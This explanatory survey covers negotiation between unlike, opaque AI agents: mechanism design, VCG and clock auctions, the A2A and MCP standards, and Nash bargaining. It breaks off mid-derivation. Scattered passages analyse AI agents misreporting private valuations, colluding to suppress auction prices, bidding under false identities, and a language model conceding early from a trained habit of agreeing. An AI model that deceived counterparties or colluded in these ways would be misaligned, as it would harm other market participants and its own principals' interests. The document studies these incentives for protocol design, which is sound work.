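# Negotiation between heterogeneous AI agents: what game-theoretic protocols can and cannot guarantee

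## What it means for unlike agents to negotiate

Automated negotiation is the use of computer programs to reach agreements on behalf of people or organisations, usually by trading offers until one side accepts or the talks fail. Researchers have worked on it since the 1990s, and for most of that time they wrote each program by hand for one kind of bargain. A firm can now give a general-purpose language model a page of instructions and have it negotiate with a program that another firm built quite differently. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out what a set of rules can guarantee when two such programs meet.

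### A limit of 90 and a cost of 60

Suppose a printing firm needs a pallet of paper and would pay at most 90 for it, and a wholesaler can supply one at a cost of 60. Each company, called a *principal*, leaves the bargaining to an *agent*, a program that makes and accepts offers on its behalf. The printing firm's agent is a language model. The wholesaler's is a script from another developer that opens at 100 and lowers its asking price by 4 each round. Agents that differ in this way are *heterogeneous*. They are also *opaque* to each other, meaning that neither can inspect the other's code, instructions or reasoning. If the printing firm's agent writes that it can pay at most 70, nobody on the wholesaler's side can check whether that is true.

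A *valuation* is what an outcome is worth to an agent's principal, and it stays private unless the agent discloses it. The *disagreement outcome* is what each side gets without a deal. Here that is no paper and no sale, which counts as zero for both. At a price p, the printer gains 90 − p and the wholesaler gains p − 60. These gains add up to 30 at any price, and this total gain over no deal is the *surplus*. A better fallback shrinks the surplus. If another supplier would sell the same paper for 80, the printer can gain 10 without the wholesaler, so a deal with the wholesaler adds only 20.

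An outcome is *efficient* if it achieves the largest possible surplus. When price is the only issue, any sale is efficient and a breakdown wastes the full 30. More issues make efficiency harder to reach. Suppose delivery tomorrow instead of Friday is worth an extra 12 to the printer and costs the wholesaler an extra 5. The best available surplus is now 37, and two agents that negotiate only the price will miss 7 of it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, score efficiency by dividing the sum of the parties' valuations for the outcome they reached by the sum for the best outcome they could have reached. Measured as gains over no deal, the Friday sale scores 30/37, or about 0.81, and a breakdown scores zero.

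Efficiency does not depend on how the surplus is divided. A sale at 95 still produces a surplus of 30, but the wholesaler gains 35 and the printer loses 5. To rule out such a sale, a designer needs a separate condition. An outcome is *individually rational* if it leaves no participant worse off than with no deal, which here means a price between 60 and 90.

The remaining two definitions concern the rules of the negotiation. Suppose each agent submits a sealed number to a marketplace, which sets the price halfway between them if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. If the printer's agent honestly reports a value of 90 and the wholesaler's agent honestly reports a cost of 60, the price is 75 and each side gains 15. But if the printer's agent reports 70 instead, the price drops to 65 and the printer's gain rises to 25. The wholesaler's agent can likewise gain by reporting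 80, but if both agents misreport this way, there is no sale. A rule is *truthful* (or *strategy-proof*) if reporting one's real valuation is a best choice whatever the others do, so the halfway rule is not truthful. A fixed price of 75, which each side may take or leave, is truthful because no report can change the price. But if the wholesaler's cost were 80, the fixed price would block a sale worth 10.

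Both of those rules are *budget-balanced*, meaning that they need no money from outside the parties. The marketplace could instead charge the printer 60 and pay the wholesaler 90, so that each side gains 30 and an outsider supplies the missing 30. Designers do consider such subsidies, because outside money is one way to make up for the losses that private information causes.

### Rules on one side, play on the other

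A *protocol* is the public set of rules for who may send which message when, and what outcome follows. Albayaydh and Zhao write theirs as a list of message types (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose) with a fixed order of turns and a condition for stopping. A *strategy* is an agent's private way of choosing among the moves the protocol allows. For example, a protocol might allow ten rounds of alternating offers, with no deal if nobody has accepted by the end. Under that protocol, one agent's strategy might be to come down by 4 each round, while the language model's strategy is however it turns its page of instructions into moves.

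A designer controls only the protocol. Each principal runs its strategy on its own computers and has good reason to keep it private, because publishing it would reveal the principal's limit. A rule that agents must bid honestly would not help much, since a false 70 and a true 70 are the same message. Software can enforce the rules that concern only public messages. Albayaydh and Zhao place a layer between the agents that checks each message against the protocol's rules before the other side receives it. This layer can stop an offer made out of turn, but it cannot verify that the printing firm's ceiling is really 70 without access to the firm's accounts.

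The designer can change the consequences of each move. Under the halfway rule, the printer earns 10 more by understating its limit, but under the fixed price it gains nothing by doing so and may lose the sale. A protocol viewed this way, as a game whose rules were chosen so that self-interested play leads to a certain kind of outcome, is a *mechanism*, and economists call choosing such rules mechanism design. A mechanism influences an agent through incentives, so it works to the extent that the agent responds to them as the designer calculated, which depends on what sort of agent it is.

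### Three ways for agents to differ

Two agents can differ in how they reason, how capable they are, and whom they serve. These differences need not occur together, though people tend to conflate them. For example, one copy of a model can represent the printer and another the wholesaler, so that the two agents differ only in whom they serve. A hand-written script and a language model reason differently but can both work for the same purchasing department.

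Standard game theory was built to handle agents that serve different parties and hold different information. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to deal with private information by giving each player a "type", such as a valuation, and giving the other players a probability distribution over it. Suppose the printer's agent has one chance to name a price and believes the wholesaler's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 40)/60 and, if it succeeds, gains the printer 90 − p. The expected gain is largest at p = 65, where a 25/60 chance of gaining 25 is worth about 10.4. The wholesaler's real cost is 60, so the offer should succeed.

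That calculation assumes that the seller accepts any price above cost. The wholesaler's script asks for 100 in the first round and rejects 65, although the sale would earn its principal 5. With ten rounds, the calculation is wrong in the opposite direction. The script's last asking price is 64, so a buyer who somehow knew its schedule would wait and pay 64. Neither result follows from any theorem about rational bargainers.

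The standard theory assumes that agents do not differ in this way. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. To predict one, theorists usually suppose that every player maximises its expected gain, reasons correctly from its information, and can count on the others to do the same. Truthful rules require weaker assumptions, because they make honesty a best choice whatever the others do, so an agent needs no theory of its opponent. But the agent must still find its own best choice and act on it, and a language model may not. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest one reason: developers train these models partly on human approval, and a model that has learned a habit of agreeing may concede early for reasons unrelated to its principal's interests.

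The theory only partly accounts for differences in capability. A modeller can represent a stronger agent as one with better information or a better fallback, but has no ready way to represent one that is just better at bargaining. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point to preliminary studies in which more capable assistants won better deals for their users. They also expect agents to bargain at speeds no human could follow, which they call high-frequency negotiation, so a small advantage would be repeated across many deals. The definitions above don't capture this harm. If a weak agent buys the paper at 88, the outcome is still efficient and individually rational, even though the printer keeps only 2 of the 30.

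### What today's standards carry

Agents from different firms need a common format before they can bargain, and two open standards now supply most of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The release notes for the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, include an example request that names a search tool and passes it a query (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its protocol version and the client's identity, so it doesn't depend on a standing session. The printer's agent might use MCP to consult resources such as stock levels or the month's budget, but it would communicate with the wholesaler through the other standard.

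Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, links one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: an agent card that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it, a message, a task, and an artifact, which is the task's output. In the paper sale, the printer's agent might fetch the wholesaler's card from a fixed web address, authenticate itself, and send a message offering 65. The wholesaler's agent would open a task, answer with a counter-offer of 100, and set the task to "input required". *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as a paused state for negotiation or approval during a job. The agents would then exchange messages until the task ended as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task might return an order confirmation as its artifact.

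A2A software enforces these rules, so a message to a finished task, for instance, produces an error. But the rules govern the conversation, and a task's status doesn't show whether the outcome was good. "Completed" covers a sale at 61, a sale at 89 and a sale at 95 that is a loss for the printer. "Rejected" covers both a sensible refusal and a mistaken one that gave up a gain of 30. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but there it means agreeing on text, files or structured data as the medium of exchange. The specification also makes opacity a guiding principle, so that agents can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Agents that bargain under this standard will therefore normally be opaque to each other.

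Later additions to A2A have strengthened checks on identity more than checks on honesty. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, introduced signed agent cards. A signature lets the printer's agent confirm who issued the wholesaler's card, but not whether the wholesaler's claims about its prices are true. Even the identity checks have gaps. Engineers at the data company Eon, writing in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, found that A2A does not carry the identity of the person an agent is acting for, or enough about the origin of an answer for someone else to check it, though they would still choose A2A again. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding a payments standard for shopping and merchant agents that discuss products and prices over A2A. The standard authorises the payment, whatever price the agents have agreed on.

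MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. MCP joined in December 2025, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). A2A had been with the Linux Foundation since June 2025 and joined the same body in August 2026. Rijo reports that A2A's stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, with 1.1 at the release-candidate stage. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it.

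Albayaydh and Zhao see a danger in leaving strategy out of the standards because, at this scale, whatever habits language models happen to have will become common practice. Their concern has some merit, but a transport standard that fixed one way of bargaining could hardly suit both paper sales and advertising auctions. The standards leave room for a mechanism that someone else must supply, and A2A lets developers add extensions to its core. Albayaydh and Zhao use this flexibility in their own proposal, which expresses classical bargaining and auction rules as constraints on A2A messages.

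### Who sets the rules

Who that somebody might be depends on how markets of agents come about. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they classify such economies by origin and permeability. People may build the market deliberately, or it may emerge as a by-product of everyone adopting agents. Permeability is the degree to which events inside the market affect the human economy outside, and the reverse. They think the current path leads to a large, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned. At that extreme, they acknowledge, the sandbox is just the ordinary economy with AI agents taking part. Agents already trade on a small scale. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, they haggled over goods for the company's employees.

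The distinction matters to a protocol designer because the operator of a deliberately built market can choose a mechanism and turn away agents that break its rules. In an emergent market, the printer's agent and the wholesaler's script have no operator between them, so any rule has to be one that both principals would adopt on their own. Permeability determines how far the damage from a bad rule can spread. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and warn that no single actor can seal off an agent market, because its openness results from everyone's combined choices.

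One of their examples shows what a good mechanism might add. Two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users, one who cares most about the beach and one who cares most about public transport. One assistant gives way, the other compensates it in a currency for agents, and the first spends that currency on something its user wants more. Both users can come out ahead, provided that the assistants are somewhat honest about how much their users care, or that the rules produce a sound result even if they aren't.

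Theorists propose three main ways for rules to bring that about. One school sets payments so that each agent does best by reporting honestly. Another fixes the order of offers, the deadlines and the penalty for delay, but lets agents choose their own strategies. The third has agents make binding commitments that others can check, in some versions by letting programs read each other's code. The schools disagree about how much surplus must be lost because of private information, whether real AI agents behave as the theory assumes, whether the rules still work when participants collude or use several false names, and how much anyone can verify about an agent whose internal workings they cannot inspect.

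## The case for rules that make honesty pay

Most ways of bargaining reward an agent for guessing well about the other side, as the printer's agent had to do in the paper sale. Mechanism designers try to make such guesses unnecessary by using truthful rules. Under a truthful rule, an agent should bid the same way whether its rival is a script, a trained policy or a language model, and whether the rival's code is open or hidden. The designer can also predict the outcome from the valuations alone. A very simple rule achieves all this for one common problem, the sale of a single item.

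### The second-price auction

Suppose the wholesaler has one last pallet of paper and will sell it at any price. Agents for three firms want it, and it is worth 40 to one firm, 65 to another and 90 to the printing firm. Each agent submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the pallet but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the printing firm's agent wins, pays 65 and gains 25. The economist William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961, but Li notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that stamp sellers had used it as early as 1893.

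Honesty is best because an agent's bid determines only whether it wins, not what it pays. If the agent whose firm values the pallet at 65 wins, it pays m, the highest bid from anyone else, and gains 65 − m. If it loses, it gains nothing. It therefore does best to win when m is below 65 and lose when m is above 65, which a bid of 65 ensures. The table compares its gain from an honest bid with its gain from a low bid and a high one.

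| Highest rival bid (m) | Gain if it bids 50 | Gain if it bids 65 | Gain if it bids 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 55 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under-bidding never lowers the price an agent pays, because the price is m, the highest bid from the other agents. It changes the outcome only when m lies between the false bid and the true value, and then the agent misses a pallet it could have bought at a profit. Over-bidding changes the outcome only when m lies between the true value and the false bid, and then the agent pays more than the pallet is worth to it.

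The same check works for the other two agents. The printing firm's agent faces a highest rival bid of 65, so it gains 25 with any bid above 65 and nothing with any bid below it. The agent with a value of 40 faces a bid of 90, so it would have to bid more than 90 to win, and its firm would then lose 50. This holds even if the rivals bid dishonestly or foolishly, or if m comes from a random number generator.

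If the winner had to pay its own bid, the printing firm's agent would want to bid just over 65, but it would have to guess that figure. Under the second-price rule, it only has to know what the pallet is worth to its own firm, which Vickrey called "a considerable saving in mental strain".

### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

Few negotiations concern a single item. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, extends the same idea to any set of outcomes. Each agent i reports a valuation v_i(o) for every possible outcome o. The mechanism selects the outcome o* with the highest total reported value, and agent i then pays

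p_i = max_o Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o*)

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could have had if i's preferences had been ignored. The second is the total value they get from the chosen outcome. The difference is the loss that i causes them. In the pallet auction, the other two firms could have had a total of 65 without the printing firm and get nothing with it, so the printing firm pays 65.

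A case with two tasks shows more of how the rule works. The printing firm wants one delivery in the morning and one in the evening, and offers a flat fee of 60 for each. Three carriers each have a van free for one trip. A carrier's valuation for a trip is the fee minus its own cost.

| Carrier | Morning trip | Evening trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 20 |
| Birch | 28 | 26 |
| Cedar | 10 | 22 |

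The best allocation sends Ash in the morning and Birch in the evening, for a total of 56. Without Ash, Birch would switch to the morning and Cedar would take the evening, and together they would have 28 + 22 = 50. With Ash present, they have only Birch's 26, so Ash pays the difference of 24 out of its fee and gains 6. Without Birch, Ash and Cedar would have 30 + 22 = 52. With Birch present, they have only Ash's 30, so Birch pays 22 and gains 4. Cedar pays nothing because its presence doesn't reduce the others' total.

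Birch would rather have the morning trip, which is worth 2 more to it. It could get that trip by exaggerating its value, but it would then pay 52 − 22 = 30 and lose 2 on the deal.

The general proof takes one line of algebra. Agent i's gain is its value for the outcome minus its payment:

v_i(o*) − p_i = [v_i(o*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o*)] − max_o Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o)

Agent i cannot influence the last term, which depends only on the others' reports. The bracketed terms add up to the total value, using i's real valuation and the others' reported ones. Agent i therefore does best when the mechanism maximises that total, which it does if i reports honestly. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes the rule as identifying each truthful agent's utility with the total welfare.

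This generality requires that the agents can pay and receive money, and that they value it in the same units as the outcome. The organiser may also have to contribute money. If the designer computes the first term from what each side could do without the other, VCG charges the printer 60 for the wholesaler's paper and pays the wholesaler 90, so the organiser must supply the remaining 30. This is the subsidised scheme from the opening example.

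### Why designers look only at truthful rules

Under standard assumptions, no protocol, including haggling, can do better than every truthful one. This follows from the revelation principle: if all agents in a mechanism have *dominant* strategies, meaning strategies that are best whatever the others do, then there is a truthful mechanism with the same outcomes.

The proof is by construction. Suppose each agent has a dominant strategy that turns its valuation into moves in some complicated protocol. The designer adds a front end that collects valuations and plays those strategies for the agents. If an agent lies, the front end plays the moves suited to the false valuation. The agent could have made those moves itself in the original protocol, where they were no better for it than its dominant strategy, so it gains nothing by lying.

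Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, proves a second version, for strategies that are best replies to one another on average. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so the front end halves whatever number an agent reports. An agent with value v that reports r wins with probability r/100 and pays r/2 if it wins, for an expected gain of (r/100)(v − r/2), which is largest when r = v. This holds only if the other bidder also reports honestly and the assumption about its values is right. The second version therefore requires knowing something about the other side, so the argument from opacity depends on the dominant-strategy version.

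Because of the revelation principle, mechanism designers need to search only truthful protocols to find the best result that any protocol with dominant strategies can achieve. If no truthful protocol can achieve a result, no scheme of offers and counter-offers with dominant strategies can achieve it either.

### From sensor networks to rival firms

Computer scientists used negotiation to assign tasks before they had reason to worry about honesty. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of processors can divide up a problem without a central controller. A processor with a task to assign becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement stating who may bid, what the task is, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the contract, and the winner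 may split the task and become a manager in turn. In a simulated vehicle-tracking network, one processor answered a call for sensor data with its position and a list of three sensors, and the manager awarded it a contract to use two of those sensors.

Bids in Smith's system were binding. A processor that won several contracts at once had to queue them, and Smith accepted the delay because letting processors refuse awards would have required at least one more message per transaction. But the bids contained no prices. All the processors worked on the same problem, so none had a reason to exaggerate its abilities. The protocol had no defence against a processor that did.

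In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin dropped the assumption that agents share a purpose. They imagined engineers from companies such as IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to decide how their digital assistants should schedule appointments with one another. The companies could choose a protocol together, but none could dictate how another programmed its assistant, and each would program its own to do well under the protocol. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted to show such a committee whether each protocol would lead to efficient agreements, whether anyone could gain by switching strategies, how much computing it would take, and whether it would need a central decision-maker or give some agent a special role.

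One of their examples is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers each time someone dials. Suppose the carriers' lowest acceptable prices are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder receives what it bid, the 18-cent carrier may bid 21 because it believes nobody else will go below 22, and so lose the call to a carrier with higher costs. If the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid, the 18-cent carrier bids 18 and receives 20. The caller pays 2 cents a minute more than the winner's minimum, but the carriers no longer have a reason to pay programmers to model one another's bidding.

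Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, applied mechanism design to independently designed machines that divide up tasks. Without payments, whether a machine gains by lying in these problems depends on how the costs of the tasks combine. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen named the wider field algorithmic mechanism design in a 1999 paper (journal version 2001). They also asked whether a computer could find the outcome and the payments in a reasonable time.

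### When the best outcome is too hard to find

Finding the best allocation is often infeasible. With three carriers and two trips, anyone can list all the allocations. But with many trips, and carriers that value some combinations more than the separate parts, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in feasible time. An engineer would normally settle for a fast method that finds a good allocation, and might then apply the VCG payments to it.

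Nisan and Ronen show that a faulty algorithm for choosing the winner can remove the incentive to bid truthfully. In their simplest example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. The algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, at the third-highest bid. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but then Bob would want to bid below Alice, and the two would keep undercutting each other. No bidder has a dominant strategy any more, and even Carol may end up with the item.

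VCG works because an agent's gain equals the total value minus a term it cannot affect. The same property causes trouble when the algorithm misses the best outcome, because an agent may then gain by reporting a false valuation that leads the algorithm to a better one. Nisan and Ronen prove that nearly all such mechanisms have this problem. In auctions of many items, any truthful mechanism that combines VCG payments with a less-than-optimal algorithm will sometimes withhold an item from the only agent that wants it. In cost-minimisation problems, such as sending a film over privately owned network links, the result of such a truthful mechanism can be arbitrarily far from the best.

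Under their theorem, the one safe way to simplify is to consider fewer outcomes but still find the best among them. For example, an auctioneer could sell all the items as one bundle to the agent that values the bundle most. This rule is truthful and easy to compute, but with ten bidders and four items it guarantees only a quarter of the best possible total value.

Nisan and Ronen's remedy, the *second-chance mechanism*, keeps the fast algorithm and lets agents correct it. Suppose an agent values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each on their own, and notices that the algorithm often does better if the agent hides its interest in the single items. Under plain VCG payments, it might report that false valuation, which could backfire. In the second-chance mechanism, it reports its real valuation and attaches an appeal, a small program that proposes the false one as an alternative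 input. The mechanism runs the algorithm on both inputs and keeps the outcome with the higher total value according to the original reports. An agent then has no reason to lie if an appeal can test every useful lie it can think of.

That is a good reason to tell the truth, but a weaker one than dominance. Nisan and Ronen concede that an agent who knows enough about the others' appeals might still profit from lying. The guarantee now depends on what an agent can work out, so differences in capability matter again, as they did not in the second-price auction. Still, when everyone reports honestly, appeals can raise the total value but cannot lower it.

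### When agents can't work out or send their valuations

VCG may also require an agent to value every possible bundle of jobs separately, and 20 delivery jobs make 1,048,575 bundles. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that the revelation principle can fail when sending a full valuation is burdensome. A protocol in which agents exchange only a few bits may then have an equilibrium that no truthful mechanism can reproduce, because the burden of reporting honestly would outweigh the benefit.

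Finding even one of those values may take a lot of computation. Conitzer points out that a carrier may have to solve several hard routing problems to bid well on a set of trucking jobs. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* therefore treats an agent's computation as part of its strategy. This weakens the claim that an agent need not consider its rivals. Suppose the pallet is equally likely to be worth 40 or 90 to a firm, and the computing time needed to find out which costs 5. If the highest rival bid will be 65, knowing the value brings an expected gain of 12.5, so it is worth paying for. If a rival will bid 100, the 5 is wasted. The agent should bid honestly in either case, but how much computation it should do first depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

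Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm went further and constructed a case in which a rule that gives agents a reason to lie does better than the best truthful rule. Their proof is about graphs, but choosing a panel of firms can have the same structure. An organiser must pick a panel of fixed size from a long list of firms, some of which are in dispute with each other, and payments are not allowed. Agent 1 usually has one favourite panel, which both rules then select. Occasionally it has no favourite and gets a value of 1 from any panel without disputes. Agent 2 gets a value of 2 from any panel with a dispute and nothing from the rest.

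When agent 1 reports no favourite, the best truthful rule has to find a dispute-free panel if one exists, because otherwise agent 1 would falsely name such a panel as its favourite. Finding one is NP-complete, and choosing it gives a total value of only 1. The alternative rule picks a panel with a dispute, which gives a total of 2 and spares the organiser the hard computation. Agent 1 can still cheat by naming a dispute-free panel, but it has to find one itself. The total is 1 if it succeeds, the same as under the truthful rule, and 2 if it fails.

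The example shows that designers cannot always ignore non-truthful rules, though it covers one specially built problem without payments or randomisation. Finding the lie is also hard only in the worst case, and many particular searches may be easy. More capable agents would find it more often, which would shrink the non-truthful rule's benefit without making its result worse than the truthful rule's. The revelation principle still holds as a theorem, but its premise that agents always find their best strategy fails here.

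Designers can also ask agents to reveal less. An auctioneer who calls out rising prices needs only a yes or no from each bidder at each price, and the winner never has to state its full value. Rising prices also help with another weakness of sealed bids.

### Truthful rules that bidders can recognise

People often fail to see that honesty is their best strategy under a truthful rule. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues told each participant what a virtual prize was worth to them and had them bid for it in either sealed-bid second-price auctions or ascending auctions, where the price climbs and each bidder stays in or quits for good. In theory the two are equivalent, because deciding when to quit amounts to choosing a bid. Yet the final price matched the second-highest value in 76 percent of the ascending auctions and at most 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones, where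 30 rounds of practice did not eliminate the mistakes.

Li's 2017 explanation is based on what a bidder has to compare. Suppose an agent with a value of 65 considers bidding 80 in the sealed auction. An honest bid might leave it with nothing, while a bid of 80 might gain it nearly 65 if the rivals bid close to zero. To see that 80 is still no better, the agent must hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare its two options case by case, as in the earlier table. In the ascending auction, the agent can see the right move without considering what its rivals will do. When the price is 50, quitting brings zero for certain, and staying in up to 65 cannot bring less. At 66, quitting still brings zero, and staying in can only lose money.

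Li formalized this contrast. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where an agent could first deviate from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant. Among efficient single-item auctions in which only the winner pays, only ascending auctions are obviously strategy-proof.

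This kind of simplicity also reduces how much bidders must take on trust. When the US Federal Communications Commission sold $19.8 billion of radio spectrum in 2017, it first had to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations. It made each station a series of falling offers, and a station could quit at any time and stay on the air. The algorithms behind the offers checked for interference on a network with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million links. Most stations could not have repeated that calculation, but they didn't need to, because whatever the algorithms did, a station did best by staying in until the offer dropped below what its rights were worth to it.

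Participants have good reason not to rely on an operator's assurances. Google once wrongly told advertisers that its auction was strategy-proof, which Li considers an honest mistake. An operator could also cheat. In a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees bids of 90 and 65 could invent a bid of 89 to raise the winner's price from 65 to 89. According to *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022), clock auctions, in which prices rise or fall step by step, are *credible*, meaning that the auctioneer does best by following the announced rules.

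These results bear on which auction format the builders of agent markets should choose. Albayaydh and Zhao include a sealed-bid VCG auction among their proposed extensions to A2A. Each bid carries a cryptographic commitment, which stops a bidder from changing it later but does not help an agent recognise that bidding honestly is its best strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tests sealed and clock formats on language models, along with a version of the sealed auction that describes the bid as an automatic exit price.

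Obvious strategy-proofness does not fully explain the human results. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the outcome. This "passive clock" does not change the sealed auction's rules, so it does not make the auction obviously strategy-proof. Yet it closed about half of the gap in truthful bidding between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals drop out. According to the paper, truthful bidding rose because the clock prompted bidders to consider one small price step at a time. A designer can apparently get some of a clock auction's benefit just by presenting a sealed auction differently.

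The stricter property is also hard to extend beyond one item. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) treats the single-item case as settled by the ascending auction and reports mostly negative results for sales of several items at once. Even if each bidder's value for a bundle is just the sum of its values for the items, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always achieves the largest total value, as *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) recounts. Designers of large task markets therefore face a trade-off between VCG, which covers almost any problem but is hard to compute and understand, and a clock auction, which is easy to follow but gives its full guarantee only in simple sales.

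### What kind of agent the argument needs

A truthful rule requires no assumptions about how an agent's rivals reason, but it does require some about the agent itself. The agent must know its valuation, and instructions to get paper "at a reasonable price" don't give a language model one. The agent must also act on that valuation. It may bid something else if training has left it with a habit of agreeing or if it treats winning as the goal. Whether real models do this has to be tested by experiment.

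The proofs also cover only what one agent can gain by changing its own report, not deals between bidders. If the printing firm's agent pays the agent with a value of 65 to stay out of the pallet auction, the price drops from 65 to 40, and the two can share the 25 that the wholesaler loses. Finally, the proofs assume that each bidder is a separate party. When several items are for sale, a single firm that enters a VCG auction under two names can sometimes pay less than it would under one.

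## The case for structured bargaining

A truthful mechanism also needs an organiser to run it. The printing firm's agent and the wholesaler's script have no organiser, and they must settle a delivery date and payment terms as well as a price. Most business deals are more like this than like an auction. Researchers in automated negotiation therefore propose fixing only the protocol and letting each side choose its own strategy.

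Structured bargaining requires much less of the two firms. Neither has to disclose its limit to a third party, and each reveals only what can be inferred from its offers. The deal is budget-balanced because the wholesaler receives exactly what the printer pays. Either firm can also replace its agent with a better one without consulting the other. The drawback is that the valuations alone no longer determine the outcome. Theorists have had to work out which deal two reasonable parties should reach, and then whether offers and counter-offers would lead to it.

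### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from the chance to make a deal. Nash assumed that both are "highly rational", equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each possible deal then corresponds to a pair of gains (u_1, u_2), measured from the disagreement outcome, so that no deal is (0, 0). The two may also agree on a lottery between deals. Nash required four things of a solution:

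- No available deal is better for both sides.
- If some deals become unavailable but the solution is not among them, the solution stays the same.
- If the available gains are the same for both sides, the two gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one side measures its gains makes no difference.

Only the deal with the largest product u_1 × u_2 meets all four conditions. Economists call this deal the Nash bargaining solution and the product the Nash product.

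The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that has one side on the line u_1 + u_2 = 2 and is symmetric between the two agents. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and the rule against wasted gains would make (1, 1) the solution. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), which remains the solution because removing unchosen deals does not change it.

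In the paper sale, the product of the two gains is (90 − p)(p − 60). It is largest at a price of 75, which gives each side 15. When the parties can pay each other in money, the Nash solution always divides the largest possible surplus equally. Without money, it may not reach the largest surplus. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill hands over a ball worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, a higher total but a lower product (56 instead of 60). The solution does guarantee a weaker property, *Pareto optimality*, which means no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

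A trade that experimenters have given to language models illustrates the case for bargaining over several issues at once. Two agents must divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1. Agent 2 values them the other way round.

| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Nash product |
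|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150 | 150 | 300 | 22,500 |
| All of A and 20 units of B to agent 1 | 220 | 160 | 380 | 35,200 |
| All of A to agent 1, all of B to agent 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 40,000 |

Agents that settle the two goods separately could easily stop at the even split, which looks fair. But each time agent 1 then gives up a unit of B for a unit of A, both agents gain 1, and fifty such swaps bring them to the efficient division. They can find it by trading offers, without either stating a valuation.

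In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different but also reasonable set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could have hoped for. Suppose a regulation forbids any price for the paper above 80. The Nash solution stays at 75, because that price is still allowed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops to 72, because the wholesaler's largest possible gain is now 20 while the printer's is still 30, and at 72 each gets 60 percent of its largest gain. Two agents programmed for fairness could therefore disagree about the price if they used different solutions.

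### Taking turns when delay is costly

Nash's conditions specify the result of bargaining but not a procedure for reaching it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed that self-interested players who take turns making offers also arrive at a single division, provided that delay makes a gain worth less to them. An agent's *discount factor*, δ, is the fraction of a gain's value left after one more round. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

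Take the surplus to be 1. Let x be the share agent 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share agent 2 keeps when it makes the offer. If agent 2 rejects an offer, it can get y a round later, which is worth δ_2·y now. Agent 1 should offer exactly that and no more:

1 − x = δ_2·y

Agent 2 reasons the same way when its turn comes:

1 − y = δ_1·x

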